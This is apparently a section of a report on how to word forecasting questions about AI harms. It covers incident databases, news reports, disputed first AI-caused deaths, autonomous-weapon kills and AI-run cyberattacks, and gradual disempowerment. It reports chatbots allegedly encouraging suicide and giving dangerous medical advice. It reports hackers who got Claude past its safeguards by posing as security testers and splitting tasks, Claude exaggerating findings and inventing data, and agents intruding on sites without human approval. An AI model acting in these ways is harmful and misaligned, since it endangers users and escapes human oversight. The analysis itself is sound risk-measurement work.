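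Even when people agree that an event belongs in a database, they may disagree about how bad it was. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten AIID incidents. The initiative measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

*κ* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between the two reviewers' ratings, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For severity of harm it was 0.31, so the squared disagreement was still 69% of what chance would produce. For the level of risk under the EU's AI Act it was 0.56.

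The best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five classifications, but only after the researchers had improved its instructions using the same ten incidents, so it may do worse on other incidents. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

Anyone can filter the tracker by severity to settle a question about whether it will list a "catastrophic" incident, but the result could depend on when they check. The initiative plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model and new instructions, so an incident from 2024 could gain or lose the "catastrophic" rating without anyone learning anything new about it.

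### How to cite a database in a question

A question should specify which copy of the database will be used to resolve it, because the live site keeps changing. Stanford HAI warns that AIID's totals for past years are still being revised. Editors can merge duplicates, change an incident's date, or remove an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. AIID publishes downloadable snapshots, which don't change.

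A forecasting question that uses an incident database should also name the field it relies on. In September 2024 the AI Incident Database had over 750 incidents but more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), so "entries in the AI Incident Database" could refer to either number. "Incidents in 2027" could mean incidents that happened in 2027 or incidents that editors added that year. Even the incident date may not be the date of the event, because editors who can't establish when something happened may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the article.

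A question about the count could be written like this:

> The answer is the number of AIID incident IDs with an incident date in 2027, in the first full snapshot that AIID publishes on or after 1 July 2028. Reports, issues and retired duplicates do not count. Edits made after that snapshot do not change the answer. If AIID replaces Version 2 of its editorial guide before the snapshot, the snapshot count is still the answer. If AIID publishes no snapshot by 31 December 2028, the question closes without an answer.

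The six-month wait gives editors time to add incidents discovered late. The question includes the sentence about the guide because its writer can't make editors keep applying old rules. Editors revise their rules so often that if a rule change annulled the question instead, it might never resolve. For a question that uses the OECD's monitor, the writer should also state whether hazards count and save a copy of the filtered results on the chosen day.

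Questions about whether a particular event was an AI incident are harder to write. An AIID entry is useful for finding the court filings and official reports that might settle such a question, but the entry shouldn't settle it, because the editors accept allegations.

### "Credible media reports"

Many markets resolve on "credible media reports", which are quick and free to check. Their main weakness is that many stories may rest on one claim. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI caused an accident, and that a newspaper is four times as likely to report this if it is true than if it is false. One report raises the probability to 50%. Three independent reports would raise it to 94%, because each multiplies the odds by four, but three newspapers reprinting the same agency story would raise it only to 50%.

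The cabinet secretary's secondhand claim about the November outages could easily have passed a test that only counted the outlets reporting it. Repeated stories can also affect the OECD's labels, because its system uses the most common label among the articles, and copies of one story are likely to get the same label.

News reports often appear long before investigators reach a conclusion. In April 2021, two men died when a Tesla hit a tree near Houston. Police said they were almost certain that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and news organisations reported a driverless crash. That October, federal investigators found that someone had been in the seat, and in 2023 they blamed the driver's speed and intoxication. A question about a death caused by a self-driving car could have resolved yes within a day, based on reports from dozens of reputable outlets.

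In some countries, journalists can't report such accidents. If factory robots killed ten workers in each of two countries, and the press reported 80% of the deaths in one and 10% in the other, a count based on news would show eight deaths in the first country and one in the second. A disaster that killed thousands would be much harder to hide, but a government could still hide AI's role in it. A "no" on a worldwide question therefore partly means that nothing happened where reporters could find out.

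Requiring original reporting and a delay would prevent many of the mistakes:

> At least two news organisations must attribute the harm to AI based on their own reporting. Each must cite a named official, a court document or a statement by the system's operator. Stories that rely on another outlet do not count. The question resolves one year after the event, and the findings of an official investigation override news reports.

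A year would have been long enough in the Tesla case. This wording makes a "yes" even less likely in countries without a free press, so a writer who mainly cares about accuracy could limit the question to named countries.

### Official reports, public and confidential

Companies know more about their own systems than reporters do, but the public sees little of what companies tell governments. SB 53 reports are confidential, and California's annual summaries of them will be anonymised. Unless a summary lists zero critical safety incidents, forecasters won't be able to tell from it whether a particular escape was included.

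A lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing happened. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that developers of open-weight models often can't observe what goes wrong when other people run them. They recommend collecting reports from everyone involved in deploying a model and making reports easier to file.

In the EU, the national authorities that receive reports of serious incidents notify the European Commission. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish the individual reports, and its confidentiality rules protect trade secrets. A question about the number of EU reports therefore needs a fallback in case no authority releases a total.

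The best public records are of car crashes. Under a 2021 order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency has published the reports as a spreadsheet, with fields for the date, the vehicle and the worst injury, so forecasters can download it and count the reports.

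But the order applies regardless of who was at fault, so the data can include a crash in which a human driver hit the back of a stationary robotaxi. Two companies may report the same crash, and one company may file several versions of its report, so a question should count crashes instead of reports. The agency also relaxed some of the reporting requirements in 2025, which makes later totals hard to compare with earlier ones.

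No similar public record exists for chatbots or agents. In slides for a government workshop, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) proposed a mandatory repository under federal oversight, arguing that it would provide first-hand, validated reports. The repository would be most useful for forecasting if it published each incident separately, as NHTSA does with crashes.

| Source | A question it can settle | A question it can't settle |
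|---|---|---|
| AIID snapshot | How many 2027 incidents have editors recorded? | Did AI become more dangerous in 2027? |
| OECD monitor | Did its system label a news event an AI incident? | How many separate incidents happened? |
| MIT tracker | What severity did its model assign on a given date? | Was the harm really that severe? |
| AIAAIC | Did reviewers list a controversy over an algorithm? | Did AI injure anyone? |
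| News reports | Did a named official publicly blame AI? | Was the official right? |
| California's summaries | Did developers report any critical safety incidents? | Was a particular escape among them? |
| EU authorities | How many reports did they receive, if they publish a total? | How many incidents went unreported? |
| NHTSA crash reports | Was automated driving in use shortly before a reported fatal crash? | Did the automated driving cause the crash? |

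## Disputed firsts: an AI-caused death, an autonomous kill and an AI-run cyberattack

Many questions about AI harm ask when something will first happen. One qualifying case is enough to settle such a question, but people still disagree about which candidates qualify. They have proposed several for the first death caused by AI, the first kill by an autonomous weapon and the first cyberattack run by AI.

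### A death caused by AI

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, is the first person known to have been killed by a robot. In January 1979, a machine that fetched castings from storage racks was giving wrong inventory readings or, by another account, working too slowly. Williams climbed into the racks to get the parts himself, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle struck and killed him. In 1983 a jury awarded his family $10 million from the robot's manufacturer.

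Nobody disputes that the machine killed him, but few people today would call it AI. It followed a program, and nothing suggests that it could learn or recognise a person in its way. A question would have to define "AI" in a way that excludes this case, for example by requiring machine learning. Even the claim that he was the first person killed by a robot took time to settle, because some newspapers said it was Kenji Urada, who died in a Japanese factory in 1981.

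Elaine Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died after a self-driving car hit her. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 when an Uber test car struck her in self-driving mode, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. It determined that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent hard braking on false alarms.

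Even so, the board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

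Based on the board's findings, a question that required AI to be the primary cause would resolve no. A but-for question would probably resolve yes, since the car would have had time to stop or slow down if it had braked when it first detected Herzberg. An earlier death also involved a car that was steering itself. Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a truck. People who exclude his case point out that Autopilot needs a driver to supervise it, but Uber's test car needed one too.

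Disputes over deaths linked to chatbots are almost entirely about causation. In the earliest widely reported case, a Belgian man died by suicide in 2023 after weeks of conversations with a chatbot. His widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that he would still be alive without it, but nobody can check that claim. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google, and in May 2025 a judge let most of the case go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused his death.

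The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in California in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If a judge accepted this claim of misuse, a forecasting question that excludes misuse might not count his death even if ChatGPT had contributed to it.

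Many other families have sued since. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI at 33 on 1 December. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the conversations convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The word count is evidence of what Mathias and ChatGPT discussed, but a court would still have to decide what would have happened without those conversations.

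Some of the suits make different causal claims. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes the case of a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. Their claim may be easier to prove than one about suicide, because doctors know much more about the effects of stopping an anti-seizure drug than about what makes a particular person suicidal.

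The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and a question that counted complaints would count all eight, although the attorneys general shared lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

| Wording: the first person killed… | Earliest well-known case | What people could still dispute |
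|---|---|---|
| by a robot | Robert Williams, 1979 | Whether an earlier death went unnoticed |
| in a car that was steering itself | Joshua Brown, 2016 | Whether driver assistance counts, and whether Autopilot was on in a fatal crash in China four months earlier |
| as a pedestrian, by a self-driving car | Elaine Herzberg, 2018 | Whether the safety driver was the real cause |
| by driver-assistance software, in part, according to a jury | Naibel Benavides, who died in 2019; verdict against Tesla in 2025 | Whether a third of the blame is enough, since the jury gave the driver the rest |
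| by suicide after talking to a chatbot | The Belgian man, 2023 | Whether he would have died anyway |
| by a chatbot, according to a court | Apparently nobody by 1 December 2026 | Whether a settlement counts |

### A kill by an autonomous weapon

The best-known claim about an autonomous kill comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). In March 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces, with Turkish weapons and advisers. The panel wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that explodes when it attacks. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

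The passage is much weaker than the headlines it produced. Because of the "or", ordinary drones with human pilots could have carried out some or all of the attacks, and "remotely engaged" suggests a pilot. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, but the panel didn't identify a strike in which they did it or confirm that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The "significant casualties" it mentioned were among Haftar's air-defence systems, and it attributed them to piloted and autonomous weapons together.

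Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, but that the panel had implied they probably had. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the analysts who brought the passage to public attention, wrote more cautiously that the attack would probably be the first known case of its kind "if anyone was killed", as WRVO (2021) reported. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he said that the drone could attack autonomously, but that nobody knew whether it had, and that this would be difficult to verify.

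Turkey denied it. Ozgur Guleryuz, the head of the drone's maker, STM, said that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks, according to the EurAsian Times. The defence official Ismail Demir said that Turkey's forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). Both had an obvious interest in saying so. STM had previously advertised the drone's autonomous abilities, but that doesn't refute the denial, because a drone that can attack by itself may still have had an operator that day.

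A Ukrainian claim involves more autonomy but has little evidence behind it. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test two years earlier, in which Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line in "Terminator Mode". They were supposed to find and attack any target in a given area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and that the Ukrainians concluded the quadcopters had killed them. This is weak evidence, because artillery and piloted drones kill people on the front line every day, and Kokhanovskyy has a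 commercial interest in the claim.

A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better documented. A Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that *The New York Times* gathered from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. They carried cameras and a small Nvidia computer but had no antennas for contacting an operator. The computer's files were unencrypted, and experts who examined them said the code listed the kinds of targets the system had been trained to recognise.

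Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but that doesn't establish what software they ran. Most of the other evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

Even if every detail is right, people can disagree about how autonomous the drone was. The strongest description, "fully autonomous", comes from the title of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. An operator had chosen the gas station, and the AI only picked a target within it, probably a propane tank. The drone then failed to get around a building and exploded short of the station, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported. So neither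 the operator nor the AI had selected the three people who died. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it the first documented case of a *Russian* drone with an autonomous system killing *civilians*. Her claim could be true even if the Ukrainian test and the attacks in Libya both killed soldiers.

A case from Gaza involved far more deaths and less autonomy. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. Israel's army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked every target independently. These deaths might count under a question that required only that AI propose the target, but not under one that required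 that no human approve the strike.

At the other extreme, a loose definition includes weapons far older than AI. Landmines have killed people without an operator's decision for well over a century. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, finds and attacks radars by itself, and the UN panel identified one in Libya in April 2020. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* argued that these questions of definition would not get easier. There is still no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

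### A cyberattack run by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

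Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and called this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". It didn't explain how it had calculated the percentage, which depends heavily on what is measured. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a vulnerability, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and the human spent five to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the time in these examples is about 95% to 97%. But its share of the main decisions is zero, because humans chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take.

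Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic hadn't published indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other companies check whether the same hackers have attacked them. They also pointed out that the hackers' tools were ordinary. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, doubted that hackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta had released open models, so he wasn't neutral either. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, changing the speed of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

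Anthropic had already acknowledged in its report that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that didn't work. The company described the automation that tied the tools together as the new element. It also said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, who could in principle confirm the intrusions.

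The missing traces are a good reason to doubt the attribution to China, but they matter less for the claim about AI. A list of the hackers' servers would help other companies find intrusions, but it wouldn't show whether a person or the AI had typed the commands. The evidence for the 80% to 90% figure is in Anthropic's logs, and an outside auditor would have to read them to check it. A question could have required such an audit or used a simpler criterion, such as whether humans approved each intrusion, which Anthropic says they did.

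In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used an AI model to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET had found it on a website where people upload suspicious files, and there was no sign that it had attacked anyone. Within days it turned out to be a prototype that New York University researchers had uploaded during testing. The university's article about the research, published on 28 August, appears in the reading list of Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform*. ESET corrected the origin but could still defend its headline, because the program was ransomware and used AI. A question about the first AI-powered ransomware *attack* would have excluded PromptLock by requiring a victim who hadn't agreed to take part.

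By 2026 AI's involvement in hacking was no longer unusual. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a catalogue entry on the espionage report, also lists a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, with 37 labels of the kind Anthropic gives to groups it tracks. In the Binance theft, people led the attack and hijacked an AI tool during it. The Hugging Face break-in in July went further than the espionage campaign, because no human chose the target or approved the intrusion. It might have become the standard example of a first, but it later emerged that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

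The phrase "without human intervention" is also too loose by itself. The Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988 without anyone directing it, and nobody considers it an AI attack. A question could exclude such programs by requiring a machine-learning model to choose the steps during the attack.

### The first case that meets listed conditions

Most of these claims began with one source that had something to gain. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, Ukraine was at war with the country it accused, ESET sells protection against malware, and Anthropic has an interest in seeming vigilant. The UN panel is an exception, but it published too little about the Kargu-2 for anyone to check its claim.

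Later evidence rarely settled the original claim. More than six years after the fighting in Libya, nobody has publicly established whether a Kargu-2 chose its own target there, and people lost interest in the question as stronger claims emerged. The dispute over the facts of Herzberg's death ended because a government investigator published the evidence, and the one over PromptLock's origin ended because the people who wrote the program did the same.

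A question writer can't make anyone release evidence, but can at least prevent the arguments over definitions. For an autonomous kill, the question could read:

> When will the first strike that meets all of these conditions take place? (1) The strike kills at least one person, whether or not that person was the target. (2) No human chooses or approves the particular person, vehicle or object that the weapon attacks, though a human may choose the area or site. (3) The weapon picks its target by classifying images or other sensor data. Pressure, contact and homing on a radio or radar signal do not count. (4) Investigators with no ties to either side or to the manufacturer examine remains, logs or video from the strike and publish findings that support conditions 1 to 3. The strike must take place between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, and the findings must appear by 31 December 2031.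 If no strike qualifies, the answer is "none".

The table applies the four conditions to the earlier cases, ignoring the dates.

| Case | Death | No human choice of target | Target picked by classification | Independent examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Not confirmed | Turkey denies it | Unknown | No |
| Ukrainian test, 2024 | Inferred from bodies found later | Yes, according to the drone maker | Probably | No |
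| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Yes | Yes, according to Ukraine | Yes, according to Ukraine | Not of the fatal drone, as far as the public knows |
| Lavender in Gaza | Yes | No, officers approved the strikes | Software analysed data about people, but the weapon did not pick the target | No |

None of them qualifies. Without the fourth condition, Zaporizhzhia probably would, and an operator's choice of the gas station would no longer matter because condition 2 allows it.

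Listing conditions creates a new problem if the judges are unsure about several of them. Suppose they are 80% sure that a strike killed someone, 80% sure that, if so, no human chose the target, and 75% sure that, if both are true, software classified the target. Each probability is above 50%, but the chance that all three conditions hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48%. If the standard is "more likely than not", the question would resolve yes if the judges apply it to each condition separately and no if they apply it to all three together, so the question writer should say which to do.

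An earlier case can also come to light after the question has resolved. The Ukrainian test became public two years after it happened. The question above allows at least two years for that reason, but this delays its resolution. A writer who doesn't need the date of the first case can ask whether *any* strike in 2028 will meet the conditions. One well-documented strike would then be enough to settle the question, without anyone having to rule out earlier cases.

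## Gradual and diffuse harms without a single event

Some feared harms from AI will never have an identifiable first case. Suppose 100,000 companies that each hired five graduates a year now hire three, because AI does the junior work. Together they hire 200,000 fewer graduates a year, but nobody was dismissed, and the graduates who missed out can't know that they would have been hired. Other harms could also build up unnoticed. Voters might lose influence over their governments, heavy chatbot users might become lonelier, and officials might get out of the habit of questioning an AI's advice.

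*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that harms like these could end in catastrophe. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills those roles, institutions can drift away from what people want even though every AI system does what its owner asked. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) similarly warns that the conditions that allowed modern democracy to survive may not last.

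*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption could fail if mass unemployment or unrest cut off the investment that AI depends on.

Event-based questions would miss most gradual and diffuse harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent and no defining event. It could happen without anyone dying or any AI entering a computer without permission, so LEAP's question about 50 deaths and all five levels of lost control could resolve no throughout. Incident databases record only the parts that somebody announces. The OECD's monitor has an entry for *Goldman Sachs Plans Layoffs Citing AI-Driven Efficiency* (2025), on the grounds that job loss is a harm, but a bank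 that stopped hiring without announcing it would probably not appear.

Question writers can instead use an index with a cut-off, a count of cases blamed on AI, or a trend compared with a modelled baseline.

### LEAP's question about democracy

In Wave 9, LEAP asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) will class as authoritarian by 2040. The EIU's yearly Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 10 on 60 indicators in five categories (Axios, *Global democracy score hits historic low*, 2025). The index classes countries scoring below 4 as authoritarian, 4 to 6 as hybrid regimes, 6 to 8 as flawed democracies and above 8 as full democracies (The Common Sense, *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, 2026).

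China and Russia are the only authoritarian countries in the top ten today. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects the number to stay at about two. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. These figures don't show how much of the risk comes from rapid progress, because someone who expects two overall could still give four or more a 20% chance.

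Two of the eight democracies would need their scores to fall a long way. In EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), the United States scored 7.65, down 0.2 in a year. At that rate, it would still score about 4.65 in 2040, which would make it a hybrid regime. The largest one-year fall in any country in 2025 was 0.66, in Guinea-Bissau after a military takeover, and the United States would need six annual falls of that size to drop below 4.

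The index can show that democracy has weakened, but not whether AI was a cause. The EIU attributes the American decline to cuts and politically motivated firings in the civil service, pardons for the Capitol rioters and the use of federal forces against particular ethnic groups. To estimate AI's contribution, LEAP has to compare forecasts made under different assumptions about AI progress, as it does for cybercrime.

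The count can also change without any country becoming much less democratic. If LEAP uses the ten largest economies of 2040 instead of today's ten, a fast-growing authoritarian country could replace Canada and raise the count. Small changes also matter when a score is near a cut-off. France has moved back and forth across the line between full and flawed democracy for years. The Manifold market *Will 40% of world's population or more live in authoritarian regimes* started at 39.4%, so it would resolve yes if the score of one country of 50 million people slipped just below 4.

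The answer could depend on which index is used. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses data from V-Dem, a research project that classes India as an autocracy. By V-Dem's classification, LEAP's count would already be three. In 2025 the American score fell by about 2.5% on the EIU's index and 24% on V-Dem's main index. V-Dem also recalculates the scores for every past year with each release, so a question about a change since 2025 must take both scores from the same release.

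The EIU could change its method or stop publishing before 2040. Another Manifold market, *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic*, has a clause for this, under which the creator would discuss the next best alternative with the traders. Switching LEAP's question to V-Dem would immediately add India.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count includes only announced layoffs, so it omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using its own model, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing net employment by about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, in the affected industries alone.

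Of the three methods, only this one attributes each case to AI, but it relies on what employers say. Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, since investors would rather hear that AI has made a company efficient than that sales are weak or managers hired too many people. Journalists can exaggerate it too. Many people linked Amazon's 14,000 job cuts in October 2025 to AI, but Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said they were "not even really AI-driven". In a survey around the same time, Goldman's investment bankers said that only 11% of their clients were actively cutting jobs because of AI.

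Other employers avoid attributing job cuts to AI, perhaps because doing so would anger staff, customers or politicians. A working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarised by News Quantified, reports a survey of 750 American finance chiefs whose plans implied about 502,000 AI-related job cuts across the economy in a year. Companies had publicly attributed only 55,000 cuts to AI the year before. The ninefold difference probably overstates how much companies conceal, because it compares one year's plans with the previous year's announcements, and finance chiefs may have included jobs they would leave unfilled.

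Even an honest employer might not know whether to attribute layoffs to AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm publishes a monthly count of layoffs, says that companies are moving money from jobs to AI whether or not AI replaces the workers. If a company dismisses 500 people to pay for chips, AI caused the layoffs under a but-for test, even though no AI does their work. A question should state whether such layoffs count as caused by AI.

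The stated reasons for job cuts can change much faster than the technology. Challenger's firm counted 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, a record, and 1,265 in October, the lowest of the year. AI can't have become 30 times less disruptive in five months. Market and economic conditions overtook AI as the most commonly cited reason for the year's cuts.

A recession could raise or lower the number of layoffs attributed to AI. According to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns. AI-related cuts might therefore surge in a recession unrelated to AI. But companies might also blame the economy for layoffs caused by AI. Higher interest rates create the same problem on a smaller scale.

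The tally measures gross harm. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting that figure from the tally would be a mistake, because the construction jobs are temporary and go to different people, and the figure is a statistical estimate rather than a count of announcements.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

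A baseline question compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, as with excess deaths. The best-known study of this kind for jobs is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses payroll records from the company ADP. The baseline for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as customer service, is the employment of people their age in less exposed occupations. In simplified form, with both groups set to 100 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022,

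gap = 1 − (exposed employment / less exposed employment).

If employment in exposed occupations fell from 100 to 89 and employment elsewhere rose from 100 to 110, the gap would be 19%. It would also be 19% if exposed employment stayed at 100 and employment elsewhere grew to 123.5. A 19% gap therefore doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs, or even that any did.

| Study | People | Compared with | Result |
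|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, November 2025 | Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | Less exposed workers, allowing for changes at each firm | Employment down 16% in relative terms |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2026 | The same age group, to June 2026 | Less exposed workers of the same age | Employment 19% below the baseline |
| Fairlie and Wu, September 2026 | Recent college graduates, summer 2026 | Earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees | No significant rise in unemployment |

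The first two results, 16% and 19%, come from different calculations, so they can't be compared directly. On the later measure, the gap was about 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of economy-wide job losses.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a government survey of households and found no significant increase in unemployment, even after adding people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. Both results could be right. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a restaurant job, employment in exposed occupations falls but unemployment doesn't rise. A question about whether AI is "hurting young workers' employment" could therefore resolve either way, depending on which study the judge preferred.

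Neither study proves what effect AI had. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) lists caveats from the August revision: the gap shrinks after controlling for education, part of the trend began before generative AI spread, and the payroll data show a larger gap than some national surveys. Rising interest rates are an obvious possible explanation for the early part of the trend. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had expanded when borrowing was cheap cut their hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2025 version partly addresses this, because its result held without technology firms and it controlled for shocks that hit a whole company. But those controls would not remove the effect of higher rates if a company responded by cutting junior jobs first.

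A forecasting question could use the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which continues the series, but it should specify the method as well as the source, because a source's method can change. For example, Lichtenberg notes that the Census Bureau broadened the wording of its survey of businesses' AI use in November 2025 to cover "any business function", so forecasters can't directly compare later figures with earlier ones.

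### Measuring what is available

One objection to all these questions is that they rely on data somebody already collects, which may have little to do with the harm. Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which GDP grows quickly and elections continue, but people have little say in either the economy or the government. Standard measures would look healthy in that future. They also quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano's warning that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", at the expense of everything else. A long run of reassuring answers could then do harm by leading governments to believe that nothing is wrong.

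This is a good reason not to rely on one measure, but several imperfect measures can still separate rival predictions if each has a stated baseline. For example, three explanations of the gap in young people's employment predict different things. If high interest rates caused the gap, it should close after rates fall. If AI replaces only junior work, the gap should persist, but none should open for experienced workers. If AI is gradually replacing whole occupations, a gap should open for experienced workers too. Forecasts of both gaps for 2029 would show which outcome each forecaster expects, and the results would count against at least one of the explanations.

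Like news reports, the measures need to be reasonably independent of one another. If one recession worsened three of them, those three would amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

Repeating the questions also helps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that LEAP's practice of returning to the same panel may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. For slow harms, this could provide useful information years before any question resolves.

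### Human control of institutions in three questions

The claim "AI is eroding human control of institutions" is too vague to resolve without a definition of control and a threshold for erosion. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. The three questions below cover the economy, public administration and national government.

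> Will labour's share of US GDP in 2035 be at least five percentage points below its 2015–2024 average, with both figures taken from the first Penn World Table release to cover 2035? If no such release appears by the end of 2040, the question closes without an answer.

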